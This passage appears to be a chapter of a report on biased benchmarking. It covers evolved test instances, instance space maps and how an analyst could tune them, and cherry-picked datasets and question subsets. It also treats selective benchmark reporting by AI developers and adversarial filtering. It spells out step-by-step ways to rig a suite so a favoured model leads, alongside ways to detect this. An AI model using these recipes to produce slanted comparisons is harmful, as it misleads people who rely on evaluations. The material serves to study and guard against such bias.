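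Dominance also appeared in bin packing, where the task is to fit items into as few bins as possible. The search found 1,476 instances on which a rule called Best Fit wins and 855 for First Fit, but only 11 for Worst Fit and none for Next Fit, which considers only the bin it is currently filling. Yet an earlier search by Alissa and colleagues had used a great deal of computation to produce 1,000 instances on which Next Fit wins, so a search that finds none may have stopped too soon.

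Marrero and colleagues also compared the speed of three leading exact knapsack solvers on problems with 1,000 items. They obtained 87,492 new instances, most of them in regions of the map that established collections leave empty. Few favoured Expknap, which can take more than 15 seconds on instances its rivals solve in milliseconds. The total is weak evidence of variety because the team had cut the minimum distance between instances from 3 to one ten-millionth.

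Pooling several runs also produces instances with repeated features. Marrero Díaz (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation Methods for Instance Generation in Optimisation Domains*, ran the novelty search 30 times for each of the four packing rules and collected 5,290 instances, of which only 28% had distinct features. A plain search for large gaps gave 890 instances, of which 41% were distinct. Novelty search still produced more distinct instances, roughly 1,480 compared with 365.

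### Why variety makes a one-sided suite harder to recognise

An inspector who notices that a suite consists of near-copies can count each group of copies once, which shrinks the favoured solver's lead. One weakness in the rival may also explain every loss, as LKH's candidate list did for many of the instances evolved for EAX. Varied instances leave no such group to remove. They spread over much of the map, as a fair sample would, and the favoured solver's lead ranges from almost nothing to very large, so the results look less suspicious. Marrero and colleagues wanted this variety to train algorithm selectors and didn't test whether it would fool anyone, but the same properties would help someone hide that a suite was built to favour one solver.

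The disguise is incomplete because the search varies the instances only in the features it measures. When Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2023) measured novelty on a simplified map of the features, the search filled different regions than it had with the original features. The bin-packing instances have a more obvious flaw, which is that none of the 2,342 contained an item weighing between a quarter and a third of a bin, even though weights ran from 20 to 100 and each bin held 150. A random instance of the same size would have about 19 such items out of 120, so anyone who counted them would see that the suite was not a random sample.

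Instances that favour the same solver also tend to lie close together. In the knapsack experiments, each target solver's instances formed a cluster that, according to Marrero and colleagues, another program could easily classify. A suite tuned for one solver would fill that solver's part of the map and leave the others' parts nearly empty, even if its instances looked varied when compared only with each other.

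## Instance space analysis: mapping instances to guard against a biased choice

To see whether a test suite is concentrated where one solver does well, an inspector needs a map that also covers the instances the suite leaves out. Kate Smith-Miles, Mario Andrés Muñoz and their colleagues have developed a standard way of drawing such maps, which they call instance space analysis, and recommend it as a check on benchmarks that suit some solvers better than others. But several of the analyst's own choices in drawing the map also affect which solver looks stronger.

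Smith-Miles, Muñoz and Neelofar (2020) trace instance space analysis to three papers on graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Their *Melbourne Algorithm Test Instance Library with Data Analytics* (MATILDA) puts the method online.

### From features to a map

The method builds on a framework for algorithm selection that the computer scientist John Rice published in 1976. Rice distinguished the problems of interest, their features, the available algorithms, and each algorithm's score on each problem. In *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022) use the same data to place every instance on a plane.

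Their example is university timetabling, where a solver assigns courses to rooms and periods with as few conflicts as possible. They had 8,199 instances. Only 21 were real, from the University of Udine. Another 4,492 came from a random generator, and 3,686 from a version of it that the team had adjusted to produce more realistic timetables and to separate solvers better. They compared SACP and TSCS, two of the best solvers in a 2007 competition. The analysis goes as follows:

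1. Measure the features of every instance. Here there were 32, such as the number of courses and the slack, which is the number of seats available minus the number needed.
2. Run the solvers and label each result as good or not good. In this study a result is good if it is no worse than the other solver's.
3. Select features. Keep those that correlate with the scores of at least one solver, sort similar ones into groups, and take one from each group, choosing the combination that best predicts the labels. Seven of the 32 remained.
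4. Project the instances onto a plane by giving each one two coordinates, both weighted sums of its features.
5. Draw the boundary of what is possible. Combine the highest and lowest values of the features in every way, drop the combinations that the correlations between features make implausible, project the rest, and draw a line around them.
6. Outline the footprint of each solver, which is the region where the results lead one to expect good performance.
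7. Look for gaps, create instances to fill them, and start again.

The mathematics is in step 4. Let F hold the features of all instances, Y the solvers' scores and Z the coordinates. The program looks for three matrices A, B and C that minimise

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF.

A turns features into coordinates, while B and C turn the coordinates back into estimates of the features and the scores. If the total is small, features and scores rise or fall steadily across the map, so instances that are hard for a solver lie towards one side instead of being scattered. On the timetabling map, large instances lie to the left and tightly constrained ones at the bottom. Because Y is in the formula, the layout depends on which solvers the analyst compares.

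Three numbers describe a footprint. Its area, as a share of the map, measures the range of instances the solver handles well. Its density, the number of instances per unit of area, measures the amount of evidence. Its purity is the share of instances inside it on which the solver did well.

A plain count of wins gives a confusing picture of the two timetabling solvers:

| Instances | SACP better | TSCS better | Tied |
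|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 |
| Adjusted to be more realistic | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 |
| Real (Udine) | 8 | 10 | 3 |

An organiser would report a clear win for TSCS using only the random instances, but a narrow win for SACP using only the adjusted ones. The map helps to explain the difference. SACP does best when there are more than 400 spare seats, and TSCS when there are between 200 and 400. Many of the random instances lie in a region where the two solvers always tie. The real instances lie far from the random ones, so a win on random timetables is poor evidence of how a solver would do on Udine's timetables.

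### Footprints of five black-box optimisers

In black-box optimisation, a solver looks for the lowest point of a function whose formula it can't see. It can only try inputs and read off the outputs. Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Continuous Black-Box Optimization Algorithms via Footprints in Instance Space*, mapped 1,440 functions from COCO, a standard benchmark. These were 24 basic shapes in 15 variants each, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 input variables. The table compares simple counts, taken on the third of the functions that they held back for testing, with the areas of the predicted footprints:

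| Solver | Functions solved | Area where it should succeed | Functions on which it is fastest | Area where it should be fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPOP-CMA-ES | 95.8% | 97.4% | **42.7%** | 23.8% |
| (1+1)CMA-ES | 65.6% | 60.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Nelder–Doerr | 59.4% | 62.8% | 25.0% | **36.7%** |
| BFGS | 43.8% | 44.1% | 15.6% | 2.7% |
| LSstep | 30.2% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 3.5% |

BIPOP-CMA-ES is a good general choice. LSstep works only when each variable can be adjusted separately, so an average over the benchmark would be unlikely to suggest it. But LSstep does well on some problems where BIPOP-CMA-ES does not, so Muñoz and Smith-Miles recommend using the two together, with Nelder–Doerr as a third algorithm.

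The last two columns show that BIPOP-CMA-ES is fastest on the most functions, but Nelder–Doerr is fastest over the largest area of the map. Nelder–Doerr does best on functions with few variables, and these take up more of the map. Functions with more variables lie closer together because the features, which a program estimates from a sample of points, distinguish functions less well as the number of variables grows. Part of Nelder–Doerr's lead in area therefore probably comes from the features rather than the solver.

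### Filling the empty regions

In *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2020) evolved new functions to fill gaps in the 2017 map. Their search builds formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It minimises a fitness function that is mainly the distance between the candidate's features and those of a chosen target point, plus a penalty for formulas that leave out some of the variables. Calculating this fitness doesn't require running a solver.

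Suppose the target is at (6, −6) on the map. Two solvers take the same time on a candidate instance at (5, −6), but on another at (0, 0), one solver is a thousand times faster than the other. A search that rewards gaps in solving time, like the one that evolved instances to favour EAX or LKH, keeps the second candidate. The target-point search keeps the first because it is 1 unit from the target, while the second is about 8.5 units away. For graph colouring, Bowly (2014) set out to use one genetic algorithm to find both graphs that are hard for a given algorithm and graphs in regions that random generation doesn't reach.

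Muñoz and Smith-Miles argue that searches that maximise a gap exaggerate the strengths and weaknesses of the solvers. They also object that these searches produce only extreme cases, which reveal little about when a small change in a problem makes a solver start to fail. When they placed functions evolved by Langdon and Poli's method on their map, most of them fell in one area that COCO already covered. The functions evolved towards target points spread much more widely.

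Yet this search, which never ran a solver, produced a set that was much harder for one solver than for the others. Muñoz and Smith-Miles tested BIPOP-CMA-ES, BFGS and a version of Nelder–Mead on the 1,520 new functions. They called a function uniquely hard for a solver if it needed at least ten times as many evaluations as the other solvers, and uniquely easy in the reverse case. Of the 333 functions that met either definition, 275 were uniquely hard for BFGS. BFGS follows the slope of a function, and nothing in the search favoured formulas with usable slopes.

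Some of these functions also show a limit of the map, whose features evidently miss something that affects BFGS's performance. For 600 of them, all with two variables, the search tried to match the features of existing COCO functions and mostly came close. Yet 25% of these imitations were uniquely hard for BFGS, compared with 11% of COCO's own two-variable functions. The two sets lie in nearly the same places on the map, so somebody could replace one with the other and make the suite much harder for BFGS without visibly changing its coverage.

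### The case for the map, and its condition

Smith-Miles and Muñoz criticise ordinary benchmarking because researchers usually report an average over a suite inherited from earlier papers, with no way to check whether the suite is varied enough or suits some solvers more than others. The average also hides the kinds of instance on which each solver fails. A map of the instances shows where the suite has gaps or clusters, and footprints connect a solver's success to properties such as slack. Smith-Miles and Muñoz expect this to make the comparison of solvers more objective, provided that it rests on "a demonstrably unbiased and diverse choice of test instances".

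The map can help to show that the instances are diverse, but it is less suited to showing that they are unbiased, because the analyst builds it from the same instances whose selection is in doubt. Those instances determine which features correlate with performance, how the projection weights them and, unless theory supplies limits for the features, where the boundary runs. Smith-Miles and Muñoz mention later work that first thins out over-represented instances, because too many of one kind can affect the choice of features, the projection and the predictions. In 2020, Muñoz and Smith-Miles also wrote that their map depended on the choice of instances, algorithms and features, and that they did not consider it definitive.

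A suite that covers the map evenly gives regions with few practical problems the same weight as regions full of them, so it is also not a fair sample of the problems people meet. For example, some functions evolved at the edges of the black-box map are almost entirely flat, and it seems unlikely that anyone would need to optimise them. Such a suite is useful for stress-testing a solver, but not for estimating how well it will do in practice.

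### How an analyst could tune the map

In the studies above, the researchers chose their settings to make the map accurate and readable, but someone who prefers one solver could choose settings that favour it.

An analyst first has to choose which features the map is built from. In 2017, Muñoz and Smith-Miles had nine left after removing near-duplicates, which allows 466 combinations of three or more. The best combination differed from solver to solver, so a shared map had to give up some accuracy. The combination with the lowest average error put too many functions on the same spot, so they chose one with five features whose error was 2.9% higher. Their technical reasons were sound, but an analyst could also compute all 466 maps and publish the one on which a favourite has the largest footprint, and readers would see at most a slightly less accurate map.

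The scale of a feature also affects how large a solver's region appears. Suppose instances range from 100 to 10,000 cities and solver A is better below 1,000. On an ordinary scale, A's region covers 9% of the range. On a logarithmic scale it covers 50%, because 1,000 is halfway between 100 and 10,000 in powers of ten. The standard toolkit applies a transformation from the same family as the logarithm to every feature and estimates its strength from the data, but the analyst can switch this step off.

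An analyst can also optimise the projection directly. Sim and Hart (2022) did this openly and for a legitimate purpose in *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*. They took 950 travelling salesman instances that earlier researchers had evolved to be easy or hard for the two Lin–Kernighan variants, and evolved formulas that turn an instance's features into two coordinates. One of their fitness functions rewards a layout if the 15 nearest neighbours of each instance have the same winner as that instance. They then trained a program to predict the winner from the coordinates and tested it on instances they hadn't used in training.

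With the same 17 features, a program that predicts the winner from an instance's nearest neighbours was right 97% of the time on the evolved layouts and 85% on a layout from principal component analysis, a standard projection that doesn't use the solvers' results. Always guessing the more frequent winner would have scored about 80%, so the improvement is large. Runs of the same search produced considerably different layouts with almost the same accuracy, so an analyst could choose among many maps that predict about equally well. Sim and Hart rewarded separation whichever solver won. Replacing their fitness function with the footprint area of a named solver would make the search signed, favouring that solver, though they did not try this.

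Changing the definition of "good" performance can reverse a comparison even when every instance stays in the same place on the map. Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition somewhat arbitrary but influential, as their own timetabling study shows. If both solvers count as good when they tie, TSCS has the larger footprint, at 80.2% of the map against 77.3% for SACP. If only the better solver counts and ties are broken at random, SACP leads by 36.5% to 29.6%. Smith-Miles and Muñoz give little weight to SACP's lead because its footprint is sparser, but someone promoting SACP could report the lead and omit the density.

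When the regions assigned to two solvers overlap, a rule decides which solver gets the overlap. In 2017 it went to the solver with the larger region, while the current toolkit gives it to the solver with the higher share of wins in the overlap. Such rules can matter, since about a third of the black-box map had no clear winner.

Finally, the analyst decides which regions to fill. Suppose that solver A solves every instance in 40% of the map and none elsewhere, and that B solves exactly the others. The suite has 100 instances, spread evenly. An organiser then adds 100 more, all from A's region:

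| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved before | 40% | 60% |
| Instances solved after | 70% | 30% |
| Footprint area, before and after | 40% | 60% |
| Footprint density before (map average = 100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Footprint density after | 175% | 50% |

The ranking by average score reverses, but the footprints stay where they are, and the densities show that instances were added. The method therefore protects well against a crude attempt to pad a suite.

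It works less well if the region was empty. If the original instances had left half of A's region empty, A's footprint would have covered 20% of the map, and filling the empty half would have doubled it. A supporter of A could fill that gap, or a supporter of B could leave it open, without misreporting anything. The toolkit also measures area as a share of the region that the instances enclose, so adding instances beyond the old edge enlarges that region and reduces the share of every solver that fails on them. A search can also fill gaps to benefit one solver, as Marrero and colleagues did when they spread knapsack instances over the map while rewarding those that favoured a target solver.

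Some of these choices are easier for a reader to check than a tuned suite. If the analyst publishes the table of features and scores, anyone can redraw the map with other features, scales and thresholds without running a solver again. A lead that appears in most versions of the map is unlikely to come from a convenient setting. But redrawing the map can't account for instances that nobody generated or features that nobody measured.

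### Maps for classifiers and language models

In 2018, Muñoz, Smith-Miles and two colleagues applied the method to machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from examples how to sort cases into categories. Each point on their map is a whole dataset, and the classifiers take the place of the solvers. Most earlier maps had used principal component analysis. According to Sim and Hart, the classifier map used a new projection designed to preserve both features and performance, which became the standard projection in step 4.

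Researchers can measure the complexity of a dataset in several ways, but it is less obvious what to measure about a single exam question. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty with new kinds of optimisation problem, for which nobody has defined good features. Without using features, its method infers that two instances are similar if a range of algorithms respond to them in similar ways. In an AI evaluation, two questions would be neighbours if the same models get them right. Such a map would avoid the need to choose features, but it would depend even more on which models are chosen.

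*JE-IRT* (2025) comes closer to a map of exam questions. It represents each question from ten language-model benchmarks with 256 numbers and projects the questions onto a plane. Questions from MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, spread widely, while those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lie close together, so a lead on GPQA is evidence about a much smaller region of the map than a lead on MMLU.

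Crowding can distort the average here as well. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly a model's performance is distributed over a benchmark's topics, across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. In ARC-Easy, a benchmark of science questions, biology is so common that it outweighs other topics. A model that is unusually good at biology would benefit from this even if nobody intended it.

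The most detailed map of this kind uses the concepts inside a model as features. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, rely on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts. Another program gives each concept a label, such as "Historical date and time period formatting". They run every benchmark item through the model and record how strongly each concept responds, averaged over the words of the item. This gives two numbers per concept:

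- coverage = total activation of the concept in the benchmark ÷ average total activation of all concepts
- score = sum of (result on the item × activation) ÷ sum of activations

If a concept has an activation of 3 on an item the model gets right and 1 on an item it gets wrong, the model scores 3 ÷ 4 = 75% on that concept. Coverage corresponds roughly to density on an instance map, and the scores show where a model is strong, as a footprint does. But there is no boundary of possible items and no measure of area.

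Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. Across ten benchmarks, coverage of the concepts inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was very uneven. English football was among the most covered concepts, while 314 were missing altogether, including some about explaining the assistant's own limitations. Compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. An organiser could use such a list to make a benchmark more balanced, or to find and leave out topics that a favoured model handles badly.

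One of their experiments comes close to that second use. They removed the 100 items most closely associated with the 100 concepts on which Llama scored best, and the median score over all concepts fell by 0.6% on average. Removing the items associated with the 100 worst concepts raised the median by 1.3%. Each removal took out less than 1% of the data. These are small changes in one model's scores, produced by a crude selection by concept, and the experiment didn't measure Llama's lead over a rival. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a low score on a concept may only mean that it occurs in difficult questions, which could be just as hard for the rival.

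As with features, the analyst can choose whose concepts to use. Bohacek and colleagues evaluated Llama a second time with the concepts of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, and found similar themes, although the individual concepts didn't match one to one. So a single set of concepts could be used to compare several models. But the method can't detect that a benchmark is missing a topic if the model supplying the concepts has none for that topic. An organiser who draws the map from the target model's own concepts will therefore leave out any subject the target doesn't represent.

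## Choosing datasets from an existing pool so that a chosen method wins

An organiser who wants a particular method to win can select from a large pool of existing test problems instead of evolving new ones. The organiser runs every method on the pool and publishes only the part on which the favourite does best. Some benchmark builders drop items that one model solves easily, and others keep items that separate models regardless of which one leads, but here the organiser chooses the winner before selecting the items. Selection also avoids a difficulty with mutating exam questions, because every item in the pool already has an answer and its wording stays the same.

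The organiser can easily favour one method over a single rival by subtracting the rival's score from the favourite's on each dataset and keeping the datasets with the largest differences. With several rivals, a computer can try every combination, since there are only 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13.

### Forecasting methods on three to six datasets

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can favour one forecasting method, a program that predicts the next values in a series such as monthly tourism figures. They compared 13 methods, of which seven were classical statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, and six were neural networks. They reported a pool of 13 datasets, though their table lists 14. For each method, they looked for the datasets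 on which it would rank best by forecasting error.

Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically report results on three to six datasets. With three datasets chosen to favour it, any of seven of the 13 methods (54%) could come first, and any of 12 (92%) could reach the top three. With four datasets, six methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. Ten methods could reach the top three even with six datasets, but going from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

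Methods whose rank varies most between datasets gain the most from selection. Informer and TCN, two of the neural networks, rank anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Informer could come first on up to five chosen datasets, and TCN on up to six. But for seven of the 13 methods, no choice of four datasets could put them first, so selection, like evolution, depends on complementarity.

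### Five datasets out of 66

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) reversed the well-known result that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, is better on average than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. They compared the two methods on 66 datasets on which a program must sort cases into two categories, then kept only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression. A standard significance test on those five gave a p-value of about 0.0026, which the field would usually treat as strong evidence that logistic regression is better, although that claim is false. The p-value means that if the two methods were equally good and the five datasets were a random draw, a lead this large would occur about 26 times in 10,000.

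Asking for more datasets doesn't necessarily prevent false claims, and can make them easier for a reporter who has a large pool to choose from. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, the lead of one over the other varies across datasets along a bell curve, and a reporter publishes only the best third of the pool. The average published lead is then about 1.1 standard deviations, whatever the size of the pool. But the average lead needed for significance shrinks as the number of datasets grows, from 0.74 standard deviations for five datasets to 0.37 for 20 and 0.16 for 100.

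This is consistent with the forecasting study, where longer lists of datasets left less room for selection because the pool was fixed and six datasets were nearly half of it. The reporter's room for selection depends on the share of the pool left unpublished, and a reader who sees only the published datasets can't tell how large that share is.

Komiyama and Maehara considered a stricter p-value that assumes the reporter picked the best datasets. It requires knowing the size of the pool, and it also rejects many genuine improvements of moderate size. They prefer an inspector, who draws new datasets at random after publication and compares the average lead on them with the published one:

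Z = (published lead − inspector's lead) ÷ √(1/published datasets + 1/inspector's datasets)

With five datasets on each side, the inspector flags the result if the published lead exceeds the inspector's own by at least about 1.04 standard deviations. For logistic regression, this test detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. Small exaggerations can go undetected, so Komiyama and Maehara would also require the reporter to prove a minimum improvement rather than just any improvement.

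The inspector needs a fair pool, because new samples from a skewed pool will have the same skew. In the experiment, the inspector drew from the same 66 datasets as the reporter.

Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, made the same point with a deliberately useless method, deleting the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. This beat the standard comparison on all 20 datasets they picked, but across all 85 in the archive it cut the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19. For several years the archive's managers had asked users to pledge informally to test on every dataset, but some still reported only a subset.

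### Whether weaker models have wins to select

Choosing datasets can help a low-ranked model only if it does well on some of them. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. They called a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it had the lowest average error and was significantly better than every other model over repeated splits of the data.

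Nine of the 27 models were each the sole best on at least one dataset. TabICLv2, one of the strongest overall, was the sole best on nine. CatBoost was the sole best on three, and TabDPT and ModernNCA on one each, although all three look weak on the overall leaderboard. An organiser could therefore pick any of these three and truthfully publish a dataset on which it beats the other 26 models. TabSTAR was also the sole best on at least one dataset, but this may not reflect skill, because its training data included some of the benchmark's datasets.

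None of the other 18 models was ever the sole winner. One of them, RealMLP, still ranked first when TabArena came out, because it rarely did badly. Tschalzev and colleagues calculated that an imaginary model in sixth place on every dataset would top the leaderboard by average rank, because every rival does badly on some datasets. An imaginary model that came first on just over half the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten on four of the five main metrics.

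An organiser can therefore promote an erratic model just by leaving out the datasets on which it fails. To promote a steady model, the organiser needs a mixture in which each rival fails on some of the datasets, as with three solvers.

### The arithmetic for two AI models

The same selection works on single items. Suppose that models A and B answer a pool of 1,000 questions, and that A's supporter picks 400 of them. The supporter keeps every item that only A gets right, drops every item that only B gets right, and fills the suite with items on which the models agree:

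| | Pool | Chosen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 240 |
| Only A right | 80 | 80 |
| Only B right | 140 | 0 |
| Neither right | 180 | 80 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** |
| Accuracy of A | 68% | 80% |
| Accuracy of B | 74% | 60% |
| Lead of A | −6 points | +20 points |

A now leads by 20 points instead of trailing by 6, and every question comes from the original pool. In a random draw of 400 questions, A would trail by 6 points, give or take about 2, so the lead could not plausibly be due to chance.

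Items on which the models agree don't affect which one leads, so the supporter can accept a smaller lead to make the selection less obvious. Removing 61 of B's wins from the pool leaves 939 items and puts A ahead by one item. Removing all 140 leaves 860 items, or 86% of the pool, and gives A a lead of 9.3 points. In the 400-item suite, keeping 40 of B's wins would reduce A's lead to 10 points but make the results look more natural.

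A fair sample of 400 items would contain about 56 that only B answers correctly, but the chosen suite contains none. A reader could notice this from both models' answers, but not from the two accuracies alone.

The supporter can choose a mix of subjects instead of selecting individual items. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes suites of 1,000 items drawn from one pool in four ways, including a random draw and draws that copied the mix of subjects in two existing evaluations. Changing the mix altered scores and rankings, and reversed the order of some pairs of models. Nobody was trying to favour a model, but an organiser could try several defensible mixes and publish the one that favours their preferred model.

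When a leaderboard averages benchmarks with equal weight, each item in a small benchmark affects the overall score more than an item in a large one. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, weighted its benchmarks equally but included 14,042 questions from MMLU and only 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. One GSM8K item therefore counted more than ten times as much as one MMLU item.

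### How much of a selected lead survives

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Some of A's 80 wins may therefore be luck. If 40 of them are, and the two models do equally well on those 40 items in a rerun, A's lead comes only from the other 40 wins and falls from 20 points to 40 ÷ 400 = 10 points.

The fall is predictable because the supporter chose items on which A got lucky, and there is no reason to expect the same luck in a rerun. A supporter who expects this can run both models several times beforehand and keep only the wins that recur. If A reliably wins 40 items, a suite of 200 that includes them restores the 20-point lead, and this lead should persist in a rerun.

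Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured a related effect on real leaderboards. The top-ranked model is likely to be one that the particular questions happened to suit, so its score is partly luck. They randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points. The effect should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4 on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks.

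On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The corrections were larger for two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, at 3.1 and 3.9 points. Under their assumptions, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

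These figures come from new tasks; Xu and colleagues did not test new answers to the same tasks. The figures also apply to choosing a winning model, whereas A's supporter chooses the questions. The supporter's lead can shrink much more, because the supporter picks each favourable result separately. In both cases, a lead that disappears on a second measurement was probably luck, but a lead that persists may still come from a tuned suite. A's 40 reliable wins would reappear in every rerun of the chosen items, but B would lead on a fresh random sample from the pool.

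A supporter of one model can change a ranking more easily when the scores are close. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found no statistical support for the higher model's lead in 391 of them. This doesn't prove that the models in each pair are equally good, but when two models are almost tied, leaving out a few test items could swap them, and a reader would have little reason to find the new order surprising.

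### Which benchmarks AI developers report

When a company releases a model, it chooses which benchmarks to put in the announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 releases during 2025, and found 231 different ones. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most common in about a quarter.

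Developers therefore have wide latitude in which benchmarks they highlight, and readers often can't compare two models on the same test. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. But their data cover announcements and blog posts, not the longer technical documents. Developers can also have innocent reasons for choosing different benchmarks. For example, a company that sells a coding model will naturally report coding tests.

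A missing score is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models report their best results. Several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well. Saturation would explain the omission, but so would cost or a wish to be compared with stronger competitors.

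The scores that developers publish seem to be accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI reran the GPQA Diamond science questions on one leading model from each of eight developers. Each published score was within 3 points of Epoch AI's own, a difference that chance could explain. But a developer can still give a flattering picture with accurate scores by choosing which tests to report.

A developer can also keep the test fixed and select the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Picking the best of 27 raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good, though the increase is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, a lead selected from 27 related variants must meet the same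 threshold as one selected from 5 to 19 independent variants.

The best evidence against widespread selective reporting comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It estimates models' general capability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score, and once from ten on which none had. The models looked better on the first group by only two or three months of progress, and randomly splitting the benchmarks often gave differences about as large.

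This test could miss the kind of selection that matters most for a ranking, where each developer picks benchmarks that suit its own model. It counts a benchmark as reported for every model as soon as one developer publishes a score, so if every developer selected this way, the advantages could largely cancel out in the average. A better test would check whether a model's lead over its rivals is larger on the benchmarks its own developer chose than on those the rivals chose.

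## Removing the items that one model finds easy

To pick items that favour one model, a supporter has to compare its answers with a rival's. The supporter can also lower the rival's score without running the favoured model, by removing the items the rival gets right. Benchmark builders do this openly for a different reason. When a test has become too easy to separate the leading models, they choose a model as the "adversary" and remove the items it finds easy, a method called adversarial filtering.

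In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, B led A by 74% to 68%. Removing every question B gets right leaves 260, on which A scores 31% and B scores 0%. Real adversaries, the models used to filter the questions, score above zero because their answers vary from run to run. Test builders usually want a harder test for every model, so the practical question is how much more the filtering lowers the adversary's score than other models' scores.

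### How AFLite filters a test

The most thorough study of this is now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 language models of the generation before chatbots, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each needed training on thousands of examples of a task before it could do that task.

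They used four English-language tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Their filter was AFLite, which other researchers had designed to clean whole datasets before splitting them into training items and test items. Phang and colleagues adapted it so that the test items never influence the filter that judges them. For MNLI it works as follows:

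1. Train the adversary on a tenth of the training items. Then use it to turn every item, in the training set and in the test, into a list of numbers that represents the item.
2. Draw 50,000 training items at random and train a simple classifier to predict the right label from those numbers. Have it label all the test items, and the training items outside the draw. Do this 64 times with different draws.
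3. Compute each item's predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Delete every test item with a score of at least 75%. A test item goes if 48 of the 64 classifiers get it right, and stays if only 47 do.
5. Delete up to 10,000 of the most predictable training items, using the same threshold.
6. Return to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 10,000 training items reach the threshold, or when the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

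The filter deletes an item if a simple program can predict the answer from the adversary's internal representation of the item, so the adversary doesn't need to answer it. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

Phang and colleagues filtered each test with each of the 18 models, then tested all 18 on the remaining items. They trained the tested models separately from the adversaries used for filtering, even when both started from the same base model (the network before training for a particular task). They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs with different random seeds.

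### What the filter did to the ranking

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance. Most models still scored far above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

A model lost more when it shared its base model with the adversary. No model rose in rank when Phang and colleagues filtered the test with its own base model, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places out of 18. Because the tested model and the adversary had been trained separately from the same base model, the penalty comes from the base model and would apply to anything else built on it.

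The other models changed places as well. On MNLI and SNLI, stronger adversaries greatly distorted the order. On the two common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order varied with the adversary. Phang and colleagues think the distortion on MNLI and SNLI may be partly noise, since nearly all the scores on those tests ended up between 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items were left, chance alone would shift each score by about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread over ten points are only 0.6 points apart on average. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because 16 of the 18 models were already within ten points of each other on the full MNLI test. The filtered test also has fewer items, and the models get many of them right only by guessing.

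Many of the surviving items were ones that people disagree about. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the dataset's makers kept it if at least three chose the same label. This is the average agreement on the items that survived each filter:

| Adversary | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa 1M (weakest) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
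| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
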